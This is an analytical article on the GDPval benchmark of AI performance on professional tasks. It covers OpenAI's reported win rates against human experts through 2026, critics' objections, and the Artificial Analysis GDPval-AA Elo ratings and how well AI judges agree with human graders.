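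Constellation Research's *OpenAI calls GPT-5.2 its most advanced model for work* concluded that OpenAI was turning to real-world tasks to judge models, perhaps because it was tired of losing corporate customers to Claude. The announcement's table listed GDPval first, ahead of coding, science and mathematics. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI is clapping back at Google's Gemini 3 with a new GPT-5.2* noted that the expert-level score was on OpenAI's own benchmark, and advised readers to combine benchmarks with real-world use.

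Several people misread the headline figure. Ethan Mollick called the score "a very big deal" and wrote that GPT-5.2 "wins 71% of the time" against human experts. The model won 49.8% of comparisons and tied another 21.1%. Simo included the ties, but wrote that the model beats or ties experts on 70.9% of common professional tasks. The figure is a share of comparisons on GDPval's tasks, and a model can win some comparisons on a task and lose others.

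Mowshowitz was less impressed. The review calls the GDPval jump huge, "especially with so much noise in the grading", but judges that GPT-5.2 was not the step change its headline benchmarks implied, and recommends Claude Opus 4.5 for most non-coding questions. It also notes that GPT-5.2 was only slightly ahead of Claude in a separate ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gave both models the same basic tools and used an AI judge to compare their deliverables. The Batch's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* also puts GPT-5.2 narrowly first. This is some evidence that GPT-5.2's 11-point lead over Claude on OpenAI's test came partly from the software around it, although the AI judge may also have had different preferences from the human graders.

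The users quoted in the review had mixed experiences with office work. One asked for a banker's financial model in Excel and after 25 minutes got what they called a very compelling first draft. Another waited nearly an hour for GPT-5.2 Pro to make slides for a business presentation and received an error message. A third found the model's documents "still not actually good", but much closer to good than Claude's or Gemini's. These are anecdotes, and a model that loses to the expert in more than a quarter of comparisons would produce many good results and many bad ones.

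#### Doubts about what the test measures

The forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote that GDPval seemed "kinda fake", but admitted he hadn't looked into it enough to know what it measures. He reserved judgement until the research group METR or the makers of the Remote Labor Index published new results. Even the newer GPT-5.5 later scored only 6.3% on the index, which supports some caution. But the index emphasizes design and multimedia, so this score doesn't show that GDPval's results for documents and spreadsheets are wrong.

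Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who has machined prototype rocket engine parts, objected more specifically that GDPval had put Claude Opus near parity in manufacturing, at 47%, while Karvonen had tried it on manufacturing tasks and found it "completely awful". The 47% must refer to the September results, and it is so close to Claude Opus 4.1's overall score of 47.6% that it may not be a manufacturing score. If it is one, it rests on only 25 public tasks.

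Karvonen had been testing models on manufacturing since the release of GPT-4. *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen, 2025) describes the test, which requires a model to understand an image of a part and reason about the physical process of making it. By April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had made progress with the images, but every model still failed badly at the physical reasoning.

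Both results can be right, because GDPval's manufacturing sector includes little actual manufacturing work. Its five occupations are mechanical engineers, industrial engineers, purchasing agents, shipping and inventory clerks, and production supervisors. A model could write a good purchasing report but be unable to work out how to hold a part in a lathe. Claude's reported 17% for industrial engineers also suggests that the more technical work was harder for it, though with only five tasks the figure may mean little.

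Models may also have improved at machining since then. Andy's *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts* describes a weekend experiment that tested whether models could work from engineering drawings. They had modest success. Karvonen's objection is still a good reason not to treat a GDPval sector score as a score for the whole sector.

#### A look at the deliverables

Four days after the release, the developer Aman Arora tried some of the public tasks. Arora (2025), in a blog post titled *GDPVAL*, points out that OpenAI has released only an edited prompt from the software it uses to run models on the test, so the scores are very hard to reproduce. Arora built a simple substitute and picked 25 tasks at random from those that needed only PDF, Excel or Word files and had at most two reference files. Arora ran GPT-5.2, the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and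 Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Arora also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but usage limits hindered testing of Claude Opus 4.5 in the same set-up.

One task was to write training material to help new call-centre staff at a financial company recognise when someone is exploiting an elderly customer. It required a slide deck of about ten pages and a second PDF with three invented customer accounts for role play. All the models produced both files. Arora found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Code had written detailed guides with scripts for real calls, while Qwen's guide was minimal. Arora called GPT-5.2 the "clear winner" on another task, a weekly schedule for property managers, which Claude Haiku 4.5 did not finish.

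This shows that GPT-5.2 could produce good documents without OpenAI's own tools. It doesn't test the claim of parity, because Arora compared GPT-5.2 with other models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, and did not have experts judge their output against human work. Arora also asked what distinguishes the 29.1% of comparisons that the professionals still won. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the data needed to answer this. It has no breakdown by occupation or file type, and no ratings of how bad the losing deliverables were. OpenAI had published all of these for at least some models in September.

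The announcement quotes one grader's comments on an output that OpenAI calls especially good. The grader thought it looked like the work of "a professional company with staff" and praised the layout and advice, but noted some minor errors to correct.

#### The conference poster

Patwardhan and colleagues presented GDPval at ICLR in 2026 with a poster showing the top model at "roughly 74%" wins or ties and several models above the 50% parity line. The text doesn't name the top model, but the figure matches GPT-5.2 Pro's 74.1%, so the results probably come from the December round. The researchers concluded that the newest models "match or exceed" the quality of experts' deliverables. GPT-5.2's wins and losses support this, but a score just above 50% with ties included, such as Gemini 3 Pro's, doesn't unless the model tied very rarely.

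## 2026: higher scores, then a flagship release without one

OpenAI's best GDPval score rose from 74.1% wins or ties in December 2025 to 84.9% in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 came out. That appears to be the last win rate against human experts OpenAI has published. In July it released GPT-5.6 with a rating that compares models with each other on the same tasks. Its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, launched in September with no GDPval result of either kind.

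### The official scores

The table covers OpenAI's main releases from February to September. Results that are not wins or ties are losses. "Xhigh" is a reasoning-effort setting slightly higher than the one OpenAI used for GPT-5.2.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Effort | Wins or ties | Losses | Rivals in the same announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | xhigh | 70.9% | 29.1% | none |
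| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | xhigh | 83.0% | 17.0% | none |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | xhigh | 82.0% | 18.0% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | xhigh | 84.9% | 15.1% | Claude Opus 4.7: 80.3%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | xhigh | 82.3% | 17.7% | same as GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | – | none given | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | – | none given | – | – |

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model mainly for programming, scored the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), the newer model had "custom skills similar to those used for our previous GDPval results". A skill is a package of instructions that the model uses for one kind of work, such as making slides. GPT-5.2 therefore probably had similar help in December, and users without the skills might have received worse documents from either model.

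GPT-5.4 gained 12.1 points a month later. *Introducing GPT-5.4* notes the higher effort setting, but this probably explains little of the gain, since GPT-5.3-Codex had the same setting and did no better than GPT-5.2. OpenAI had worked particularly on spreadsheets, presentations and documents. On the company's internal spreadsheet tasks for junior bankers, GPT-5.4 averaged 87.3%, up from 68.4% for GPT-5.2. Better spreadsheets can't fully explain the gain either, because GPT-5.3-Codex had already reached 79.3% on those tasks without gaining on GDPval.

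The 2026 announcements don't list clear wins in their tables. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* has a caption for OpenAI's chart that gives GPT-5.4 70.8% wins and 69.2% ties, which can't both be right. Perhaps 70.8% is GPT-5.4's clear-win rate and 69.2% is GPT-5.4 Pro's. GPT-5.4 would then have tied 12.2% of the time, close to GPT-5.2 Pro's 14.1%, and won about four times as often as it lost. Clear wins would also have risen by 21 points since December while ties became rarer, so the headline figure would understate the progress.

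OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) includes rivals' scores, which OpenAI had left out of its three previous announcements with GDPval results. Anthropic's best score had risen from 59.6% to 80.3% in five months, and Google's from 53.3% to 67.3%. By April, all six models in the comparison had passed parity. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro must have won more often than it lost, unless it tied in over a third of its comparisons, and OpenAI has never reported a tie share near that.

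Heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* criticizes the announcement for omitting competitors' scores on many of the other benchmarks. It adds that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 only a week earlier. If OpenAI graded Claude the way it graded models in September 2025, with 1,980 comparisons of more than an hour each, the work would have taken about 50 experts that full week. That is feasible, and OpenAI may have had earlier access to the model. It may also have made fewer comparisons, which would widen the margin of error. The announcement doesn't state how many comparisons OpenAI made.

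### The Pro versions fall behind

In December, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 3.2 points above ordinary GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.4 Pro scored 1.0 point below ordinary GPT-5.4, which The Decoder found interesting, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.6 points below ordinary GPT-5.5.

Either difference could be chance. But GPT-5.4 Pro also did worse than the ordinary version on the banking spreadsheets, with 83.6% against 87.3%, so it may have been a little weaker at this sort of work. GPT-5.5 Pro matched its ordinary version on the spreadsheets. The extra computing helped both Pro versions with finding obscure information on the web and with very hard mathematics, but it didn't improve their deliverables on GDPval. GPT-5.4 Pro cost twelve times as much per token as the ordinary version, and GPT-5.5 Pro cost six times as much.

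### Did progress slow down?

Progress clearly slowed when measured in points. OpenAI's ordinary models gained 12.1 points in the twelve weeks from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then 1.9 points in the seven weeks to GPT-5.5.

Scores that follow an S-curve inevitably rise more slowly near the top. Based on the curve, GPT-5.5 would have scored about 88% if quality had kept improving at the winter pace. It scored three points less, roughly the margin of error at this level, so GDPval scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the underlying pace had changed.

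Other tests of office work suggest that GPT-5.5 was only slightly better at it than GPT-5.4. The banking score rose from 87.3% to 88.5%. The score on OfficeQA Pro, another professional test in OpenAI's tables, rose from 53.2% to 54.1%, which is stronger evidence because that score had plenty of room to rise further. FinanceAgent, a finance test, showed a larger gain of four points. GPT-5.5 improved more on other kinds of tasks, gaining 7.6 points on a test of command-line work and 11.7 on abstract puzzles.

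### What a score near the ceiling can show

Because graders disagree, even a model whose work was always better than the expert's would lose some comparisons. The agreement rate from 2025 gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each grader independently gets it wrong with probability *e*. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

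(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.71,

which gives an *e* of about 18%. A model that was always better would then score only 82%.

GPT-5.5 is above that figure, which is possible because ties count in its favour and graders presumably agree more often when one deliverable is plainly better. The ceiling therefore isn't fixed, and nobody knows exactly where it lies. Because some of GPT-5.5's wins and losses are noise, the 15.1% of comparisons it lost is a poor estimate of how often the human's work was really better.

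Progress also gets harder to detect as scores rise. An improvement that takes a model from 50% to 60% would take one at 84.9% to about 89%, and one at 95% to less than 97%. At 95% the margin of error would be around two points, so a gain that was obvious in the middle of the scale would fall within it.

Win rates against a human are also an indirect way to compare two strong models. Under the S-curve, the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 imply that graders would prefer GPT-5.5's work to Opus 4.7's about 58% of the time. For GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.2, the prediction is 67%. OpenAI compared those two models directly on a separate set of presentation tasks, and raters preferred GPT-5.4's slides 68.0% of the time. The close match may be luck, since slides are only one of GDPval's formats. Still, asking graders to choose between two models measures their preference directly, without relying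 on comparisons with a human who loses to both models most of the time.

Even so, results near the ceiling can be useful if they include more than the headline rate. For example, clear wins can keep rising after wins plus ties have levelled off. If GPT-5.5 tied as often as the models before it, its clear-win rate was probably between 64% and 73%, well short of any ceiling.

How bad the losing deliverables were matters more to an employer, because a model could lose 15% of comparisons over minor points of layout or by inventing figures. Experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing deliverables unfit for use. If the same proportion held for GPT-5.5, only about 4% of all its work would be unfit. But the proportion could easily have changed in either direction, and OpenAI has published no such ratings for its later models.

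#### A stronger opponent

The GDPval paper argues that the measure has no upper limit, because a stronger baseline can replace the human deliverables once models surpass them. The method can be extended this way indefinitely, but the published score can't, because it is meaningful to outsiders as a comparison with experienced professionals. If OpenAI replaced the human's work with GPT-5.5's, a new model's score of 60% would show that it had improved on GPT-5.5, but would compare it with people only indirectly.

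Experts who use AI would be a stronger human baseline. *Joules-to-GDP* tried this on the public tasks, and GLM 5.2 did far worse against AI-assisted experts than against unassisted ones. This comparison is also more relevant for many employers, because their staff have AI too.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have released the new versions of GDPval that it promised in 2025. In their 2026 conference presentation, Patwardhan and colleagues still describe the original 1,320 tasks.

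### How commentators read the spring scores

Ethan Mollick updated his estimate of the time a model saves to an average of 4 hours 38 minutes on a seven-hour task, after an hour of human review, according to a post reported in Blockchain News' *GPT-5.4 GDPval Results*. He had to extrapolate because OpenAI had not updated the GDPval paper's chart of savings.

The figure agrees with the paper's formula for trying a model once. With an 82% chance of success, the expert spends one hour on review and, on average, another 1.26 hours redoing failed work. The saving is 4 hours 44 minutes, not counting the model's running time. If the review took the 109 minutes that GDPval's graders needed, the saving would fall to less than four hours.

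The Next Web (2026) urged caution about GPT-5.4's benchmark results and pointed to APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of banking, consulting and legal work. GPT-5.4 ranked first on it, but when Mercor introduced the test in January, the best models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks on their first attempt and about 40% in eight attempts. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, compared the models to an intern who gets it right a quarter of the time.

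The comparison to an intern seems hard to reconcile with a model that matches experts 83% of the time. Mercor's cluttered folders and deliberately difficult tasks explain part of the difference, and so does the scoring. A GDPval deliverable only has to be as good as another person's, which may contain errors, while Mercor's tasks are pass or fail against a fixed standard. A professional without AI might not score 100% on such a test either.

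### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI stopped reporting the win rate against humans two months before Astra. *GPT-5.6* (2026) lists only GDPval-AA, the separate evaluation by Artificial Analysis that ranks models against each other on the public GDPval tasks. Its other results for professional work include 43.2% on an internal set of management consulting tasks.

For Astra, OpenAI left out GDPval-AA as well. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, claims state-of-the-art professional work and supports this with other tests:

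| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best competing model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% | Claude Opus 5: 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | Claude Fable 5.1: 31.4% |
| BenchCAD | 83.3% | 95.9% | Claude Fable 5.1: 84.3% |
| Internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | Claude Fable 5: 35.8% |
| Internal data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% | Claude Fable 5: 34.7% |

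Agents' Last Exam is closest to GDPval in range, with long professional workflows from 55 fields. Most of these tests leave far more room for improvement than GDPval, which makes progress easier to see. On AutomationBench, for example, Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score.

OpenAI gives no reason for leaving GDPval out. It still published other scores close to the maximum, such as Astra's 95.9% on BenchCAD and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test.

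OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several tests. The index included GDPval-AA in April, and if the later version kept it, GDPval's 220 public tasks contributed a small part of Astra's score. A win rate against humans can't be calculated from the index score.

Scores on the new tests are also hard to compare. OpenAI reported Claude Fable 5's score on Agents' Last Exam as 40.5% in July and 48.7% in September. Either the test or the way of running the model must have changed, and the 8.2-point increase is larger than the difference between Astra's and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

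After Astra, OpenAI released smaller GPT-6 models later in September, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra in the autumn, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises "a new standard for professional work". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the evidence included a set of legal assignments called Harvey LAB-AA and Agents' Last Exam, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost.

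Early users were less impressed with GPT-6.2 than these scores would suggest. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) describes complaints that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing a task and gave confusing answers. OpenAI thought some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that it could make the models better to use. GDPval graders see only the final product, so they would notice an unfinished deliverable but not a confusing conversation along the way.

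### Astra and the definition of AGI

The missing score attracted attention because OpenAI said that Astra probably marked the onset of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026) reported the statement in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, an article titled with the words that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used to end a press briefing.

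EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* noted in October that OpenAI had reported no Astra result on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work. The article judged that this left open whether the model met the economic part of the definition. The 99.9% in the headline doesn't settle this, because it comes from a test of how well a model learns unfamiliar puzzle environments. Astra scored only 62.7% on that test with the standard set-up of the foundation that runs the test.

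The criticism has some merit. OpenAI's tables of professional work compare Astra only with other models, so they don't show whether it outperforms people. A GDPval score would have helped answer that question.

Even a high GDPval score wouldn't have fully answered whether Astra met OpenAI's definition of AGI. GPT-5.5 had already matched or beaten experts in 84.9% of comparisons, and OpenAI didn't call it AGI when announcing that result. GDPval covers much less than most of the economy, and its detailed requests hardly test the "highly autonomous" part of the definition. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing autonomy, and its best score in July, before Astra's release, was 15.8%. A strong result on that index would have been better evidence for OpenAI's claim than another few points on GDPval.

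### Should a benchmark follow GDP?

In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis criticized the idea behind GDPval's choice of tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) calls it "a mistake" to build a general benchmark from shares of GDP or from the government's list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models pay off well, rather than from the whole economy, so they think anyone tracking the best models should test them in those sectors.

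SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* presents an alternative benchmark with 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, law, quantitative trading and AI research. The benchmark deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%.

A test on which the best model scores 12% can measure progress that GDPval no longer can. The low score doesn't show that SemiAnalysis chose the right sectors, because it comes from how hard the tasks are, and one could write very hard tasks for insurers too.

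The choice of sectors is based on a revenue forecast, and revenue is only one reason to care what AI can do. A model that helps with chip design can earn its developer a lot of money because chip designers' time is expensive. A model that does paperwork for clerks and administrators may earn less per task but affect far more people. Something like GDPx is the better choice for learning which company has the most capable model, but a test of which workers AI might affect needs to include ordinary jobs.

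This second purpose is the one OpenAI gave for GDPval. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it wanted to communicate openly how models can help people in the real world, and started from GDP because it is a key economic indicator. A broad test can also produce unexpected results. One of Claude Opus 4.1's best results in the first round was for counter and rental clerks, an occupation few people would have picked as one of the most promising domains for AI. That result covers only five tasks, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

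GDPval doesn't follow GDP closely anyway, since it counts every occupation equally. So OpenAI could answer part of the objection and keep the benchmark's broad coverage by weighting the results or adding harder tasks in occupations where models already win easily. It would need many more tasks per occupation for such results to be meaningful.

### Benchmark gains and business use

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI's economic researchers published a study of how businesses use its models. Newsroom America reports that weekly requests to frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November, or about 20% a month. Technical departments led the increase. The researchers also linked benchmark gains to faster growth in use. GDPval was presumably one of those benchmarks, since Newsroom America filed the story under that name.

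If the link holds up, it supports OpenAI's hope that GDPval could give early notice of economic effects, because business use is one of the first places those effects should appear.

The same pattern could have other causes. A new model usually comes with new features and publicity, and often a lower price for the same quality, and any of these can increase use. Requests to frontier models also rise when people switch from older models, and when an agent sends many requests for a job that used to take one. Those seven months also had only a small number of releases, so a few popular ones could produce most of the correlation.

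The timing makes GDPval's role in the study hard to determine. The study period starts in the month GPT-5.5 was released, and that was the last model with a published win rate against experts. To relate later growth to GDPval, the researchers would have needed unpublished scores for the later models, or ratings such as GDPval-AA that compare models only with each other. More requests per user also don't show that the work got better or that anyone saved time, which a win rate against professionals was meant to help predict.

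## The same tasks without the human: GDPval-AA and its Elo ratings

OpenAI has apparently stopped publishing win rates against professionals, but the testing company Artificial Analysis still uses GDPval's 220 public tasks to compare AI models with each other. In its test, GDPval-AA, models do the work and other models judge it. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating, and models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot were rated almost as high. No OpenAI model was in the top 15.

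### How the test works

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, every model works in the same open-source agent program, Stirrup, on an isolated Linux computer that holds the task's reference files. The model can run commands and code, search the web, read web pages, and view images if it supports them. It has one attempt at each task and up to 250 turns, where a turn is one message from the model, including any tool calls. It can also abandon a task it judges impossible.

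Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, which lists the current ratings, includes an example task for an audio and video technician. The model has to draw a one-page stage plot for a touring band of five, with icons for every amplifier, microphone and monitor speaker, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, and each of those needs its own connection box on stage. Judging the result requires looking at the layout as well as reading the text.

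One of three AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5, judges each comparison alone. It receives the request, the reference files and two models' deliverables, labelled A and B at random, with documents supplied both as text and as images. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can process those formats directly.

GDPval-AA first compares a new model with a wide range of others, then mostly with models that have similar ratings, because close contests provide more information than one-sided ones. A large rating gap between two models is therefore estimated mainly from chains of comparisons through the models in between.

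The current method compares models only with each other and doesn't use the human experts' deliverables. From June to September 2026, Artificial Analysis placed human performance at 1000 on its scale, but it doesn't explain in its methodology how it estimated the human level or whether its judges ever rated the experts' work.

### What an Elo rating predicts

Elo ratings come from chess. If two models have ratings *A* and *B*, the first model's expected score is

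1/(1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as half. This is the same S-curve that describes win rates against humans, in different units: one unit of *d* is about 174 Elo points.

Only differences between ratings matter, so Artificial Analysis fixes one model's rating as a reference point, currently DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 1866, which is 266 points higher, so its expected score against that model is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.665)), or about 82%.

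Smaller gaps mean much less. Opus 5.5 is 36 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 (1830), which gives it an expected score of 55%. The 95% confidence intervals are ±26 points for Opus 5.5 and ±27 for Fable 5.2. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(26² + 27²), or about 37 points. The gap is just within that margin, so the models could be equal. Opus 5.5's leads over Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) each give it an expected score of 51%, and are too small to show which model is better.

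The true margins may be wider. An interval of ±26 points is roughly what 700 independent comparisons with equal opponents, or about three per task, would give. But each model produces only one deliverable per task, and a poor one will probably lose all its comparisons. If each task counts as only one independent observation, the margin is about ±46 points. Artificial Analysis doesn't say whether its intervals allow for this.

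A model's rating also depends on its reasoning effort. Fable 5.2 is rated 1830 at its highest setting and 1753 at the next one down. That 77-point difference is twice the gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

### Why ratings from different versions don't match

Artificial Analysis has changed the test several times. In version 1, which existed by December 2025, a single judge, at first Gemini 3 Pro and later Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the deliverables. Models had 100 turns. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* of 3 June 2026 fixed the Elo scale by setting GPT-5.1 without reasoning at 1000.

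Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 2 of GDPval-AA on 16 June, with three judges, 250 turns, more software for the models and the human level set at 1000. Claude Opus 4.8 was rated 1890 on 3 June and 1638 under version 2, but the model hadn't got worse. GPT-5.5 fell by a similar amount, from 1769 to 1531, so Opus 4.8's expected score against it fell only from 67% to 65%.

Even ratings within version 2 are hard to compare. Claude Fable 5 started at 1818 in June and was at about 1756 in July, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, an encyclopedia-style summary. Ratings drift like this partly because they are estimated together, so adding new models can shift old ratings. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had improved how it chooses pairs to compare and re-anchored the scale, while keeping the version number. Later that month it replaced the judges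 with newer models.

Version 2.1 followed, also in September. It moved the fixed point to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and added a correction for judges' mistakes, called Crowd-BT. In the standard form of this method, a judge identifies the better deliverable with probability *η* and gets it the wrong way round otherwise. If *p* is the Elo formula's expected score, the share of verdicts a model actually receives is

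*ηp* + (1 − *η*)(1 − *p*).

Opus 5.5's 82% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is an estimate with judging errors removed, so its actual share of wins would be somewhat lower. If judges were right 90% of the time, for example, an expected score of 82% would appear as only 76% of the verdicts. The correction also widens the gaps between ratings, so a 100-point lead in version 2.1 may correspond to a smaller lead in version 2. Artificial Analysis reports that the order of the models stayed largely the same.

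### The leaders since December 2025

The earliest standings come from the unofficial *GDPval Leaderboard* (2025) at gdpval.pages.dev, and the January standings come from VentureBeat. The ratings for March, April and early June come from saved copies of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. The last column applies the Elo formula to the two ratings in each row.

| Date | Version | Leader | Next model | Leader's expected score against it |
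|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | 1 | GPT-5.2: 1474 | Claude Opus 4.5: 1410 | 59% |
| January 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.2: 1442 | Claude Opus 4.5: 1403 | 56% |
| 18 March 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.4: 1667 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 1633 | 55% |
| 29 April 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.5: 1777 | Claude Opus 4.7: 1753 | 53% |
| 3 June 2026 | 1 | Claude Opus 4.8: 1890 | GPT-5.5: 1769 | 67% |
| 16 June 2026 | 2 | Claude Fable 5: 1818 | Claude Opus 4.8: 1638 | 74% |
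| Late November 2026 | 2.1 | Claude Opus 5.5: 1866 | Muse Wonder Full: 1857 | 51% |

OpenAI and Anthropic alternated in first place through the spring. Between the dates in the table, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 5 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had taken the lead, and Opus 4.7 led for about a week in April before GPT-5.5 came out. Most of these leads were within the margin of error. The June leads exceeded it, although Fable 5 was unavailable to users when it topped the version 2 ranking.

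By November, Anthropic had nine of the top 15 entries, counting each effort setting as a separate entry. The other six were from Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google.

### GPT-6 Astra: fewer turns and a lower rating

GPT-6 Astra did worse on GDPval-AA than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it about 45 points lower on version 2, which means an expected score of about 44% against Sol. The lower rating may be why OpenAI left the test out of Astra's announcement, though the company hasn't given a reason. It did cite Astra's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and GDPval-AA still made up a fifth of that index on the day Astra came out.

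Astra used an average of 24 turns per GDPval-AA task at its highest setting, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. All four averages were far below the limit of 250, so Astra could have taken more turns.

More turns don't guarantee better work. According to systems-analysis.ru, Claude Opus 4.8 used about 15% fewer turns than Opus 4.7 and was rated 137 points higher on version 1. But stopping early may have hurt the look of Astra's documents. In AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test of office work, judges rate analysis and presentation separately. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by about 90 points overall, with better analysis but worse presentation. In GDPval-AA, judges give only one overall verdict per comparison, so worse presentation could cancel out better analysis.

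Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6.2 Astra was among the top 15 in late November. Claude Opus 5 was 15th, with a rating of 1730. If Artificial Analysis had rated both Astra models by then, they were rated no higher than that, and Opus 5.5's expected score against either would be at least 69%. Even so, GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Fable 5.1 on the more general Intelligence Index in September.

Astra was also much cheaper to run, at $3.26 per task compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1. These are averages over the whole index, which includes coding and science, so the costs for GDPval-AA alone could differ. The cheapest models cost less than a cent per task on GDPval-AA. These differences may matter less to a business than they seem, because even $7.63 is under a tenth of the $86 that OpenAI estimated for an expert to review one deliverable.

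### Do AI judges prefer what professionals prefer?

The most direct evidence on automated grading of GDPval tasks comes from OpenAI's own grader, which agreed with human graders 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two humans. That sounds like a small difference, but both figures include the humans' own mistakes. If every comparison has a right answer, the 71% implies that a human grader is wrong about 18% of the time. Let *g* be the chance that the automated grader is wrong, independently of the human. Then

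0.82(1 − *g*) + 0.18*g* = 0.66.

This gives a *g* of about 25%, so the automated grader makes nearly half as many mistakes again as a person does.

The grader also agreed with people less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models. This weakness is especially serious for a leaderboard, which mostly compares strong models. GDPval-AA uses newer judges, which may be better, but Artificial Analysis doesn't report in its methodology how often they agree with professionals.

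Random mistakes by the judges matter little for a ranking because they largely average out over hundreds of comparisons, but a preference that all the judges share, such as one for longer documents, would not. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested a version of this worry on questions with known answers and found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy. This is reassuring about factual mistakes, but much of the quality of a stage plot or slide deck is not a matter of right answers.

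OpenAI's published scores allow a rough check of the GDPval-AA ratings against human grading. Eleven models have both a score from human graders and a rating on the version 1 board of 3 June. The two measures agree on the order of 50 of the 54 pairs of models whose human scores differ. Ranking the models by release date does about as well, so the high agreement may show little more than that both measures reflect large improvements over time.

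The four disagreements are more informative, though some of the human scores are close or come from rounds with different shares of ties. Human graders ranked o3 above o4-mini, GPT-5.4 above Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro above GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro above Claude Opus 4.5. The AI judge ranked each pair the other way round, so both Google models did better with the human graders.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge in version 1 at that point but ranked only 58th, so any bias toward its own work can't have been large. Claude models also led the ranking before a Claude model joined the judges, so their current lead doesn't depend on bias from a Claude judge.

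The two measures differ most in the size of the gaps between models. OpenAI's scores against humans imply that graders would prefer GPT-5.5's work to Gemini 3.1 Pro's about 73% of the time. On version 1 of GDPval-AA, the gap of 455 Elo points implies 93%. The models had different tools in the two tests, which may explain part of the difference. AI judges may also be more consistent than people, which would widen the gap for the same difference in quality.

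#### Mollick's criticism

Ethan Mollick criticized both versions of GDPval-AA. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA Benchmark Criticized* (2026) reports that in April he called it not a meaningful benchmark, because Gemini 3.1 was judging other models' answers to public questions. Version 2 replaced the single judge two months later. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), Mollick still objected that AI was judging AI, that the questions were public, and that it was unclear how the human rating had been established.

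The complaint about the human rating is correct, and version 2.1 fixed the problem by removing the human. The complaint about public tasks is also fair, because a developer that trained a model on the exact 220 requests would gain on competitors that didn't. Memorizing an answer helps less with a stage plot than with a multiple-choice question, but practice on the same assignment surely helps.

Artificial Analysis shares the general concern. In September, it gave more weight in its index to tests with private tasks or answers to prevent gaming, and it listed GDPval-AA among the tests without them. GDPval-AA's weight fell from 20% in June to 10% in September, and the company removed the test from the index in October. It still publishes the ratings separately.

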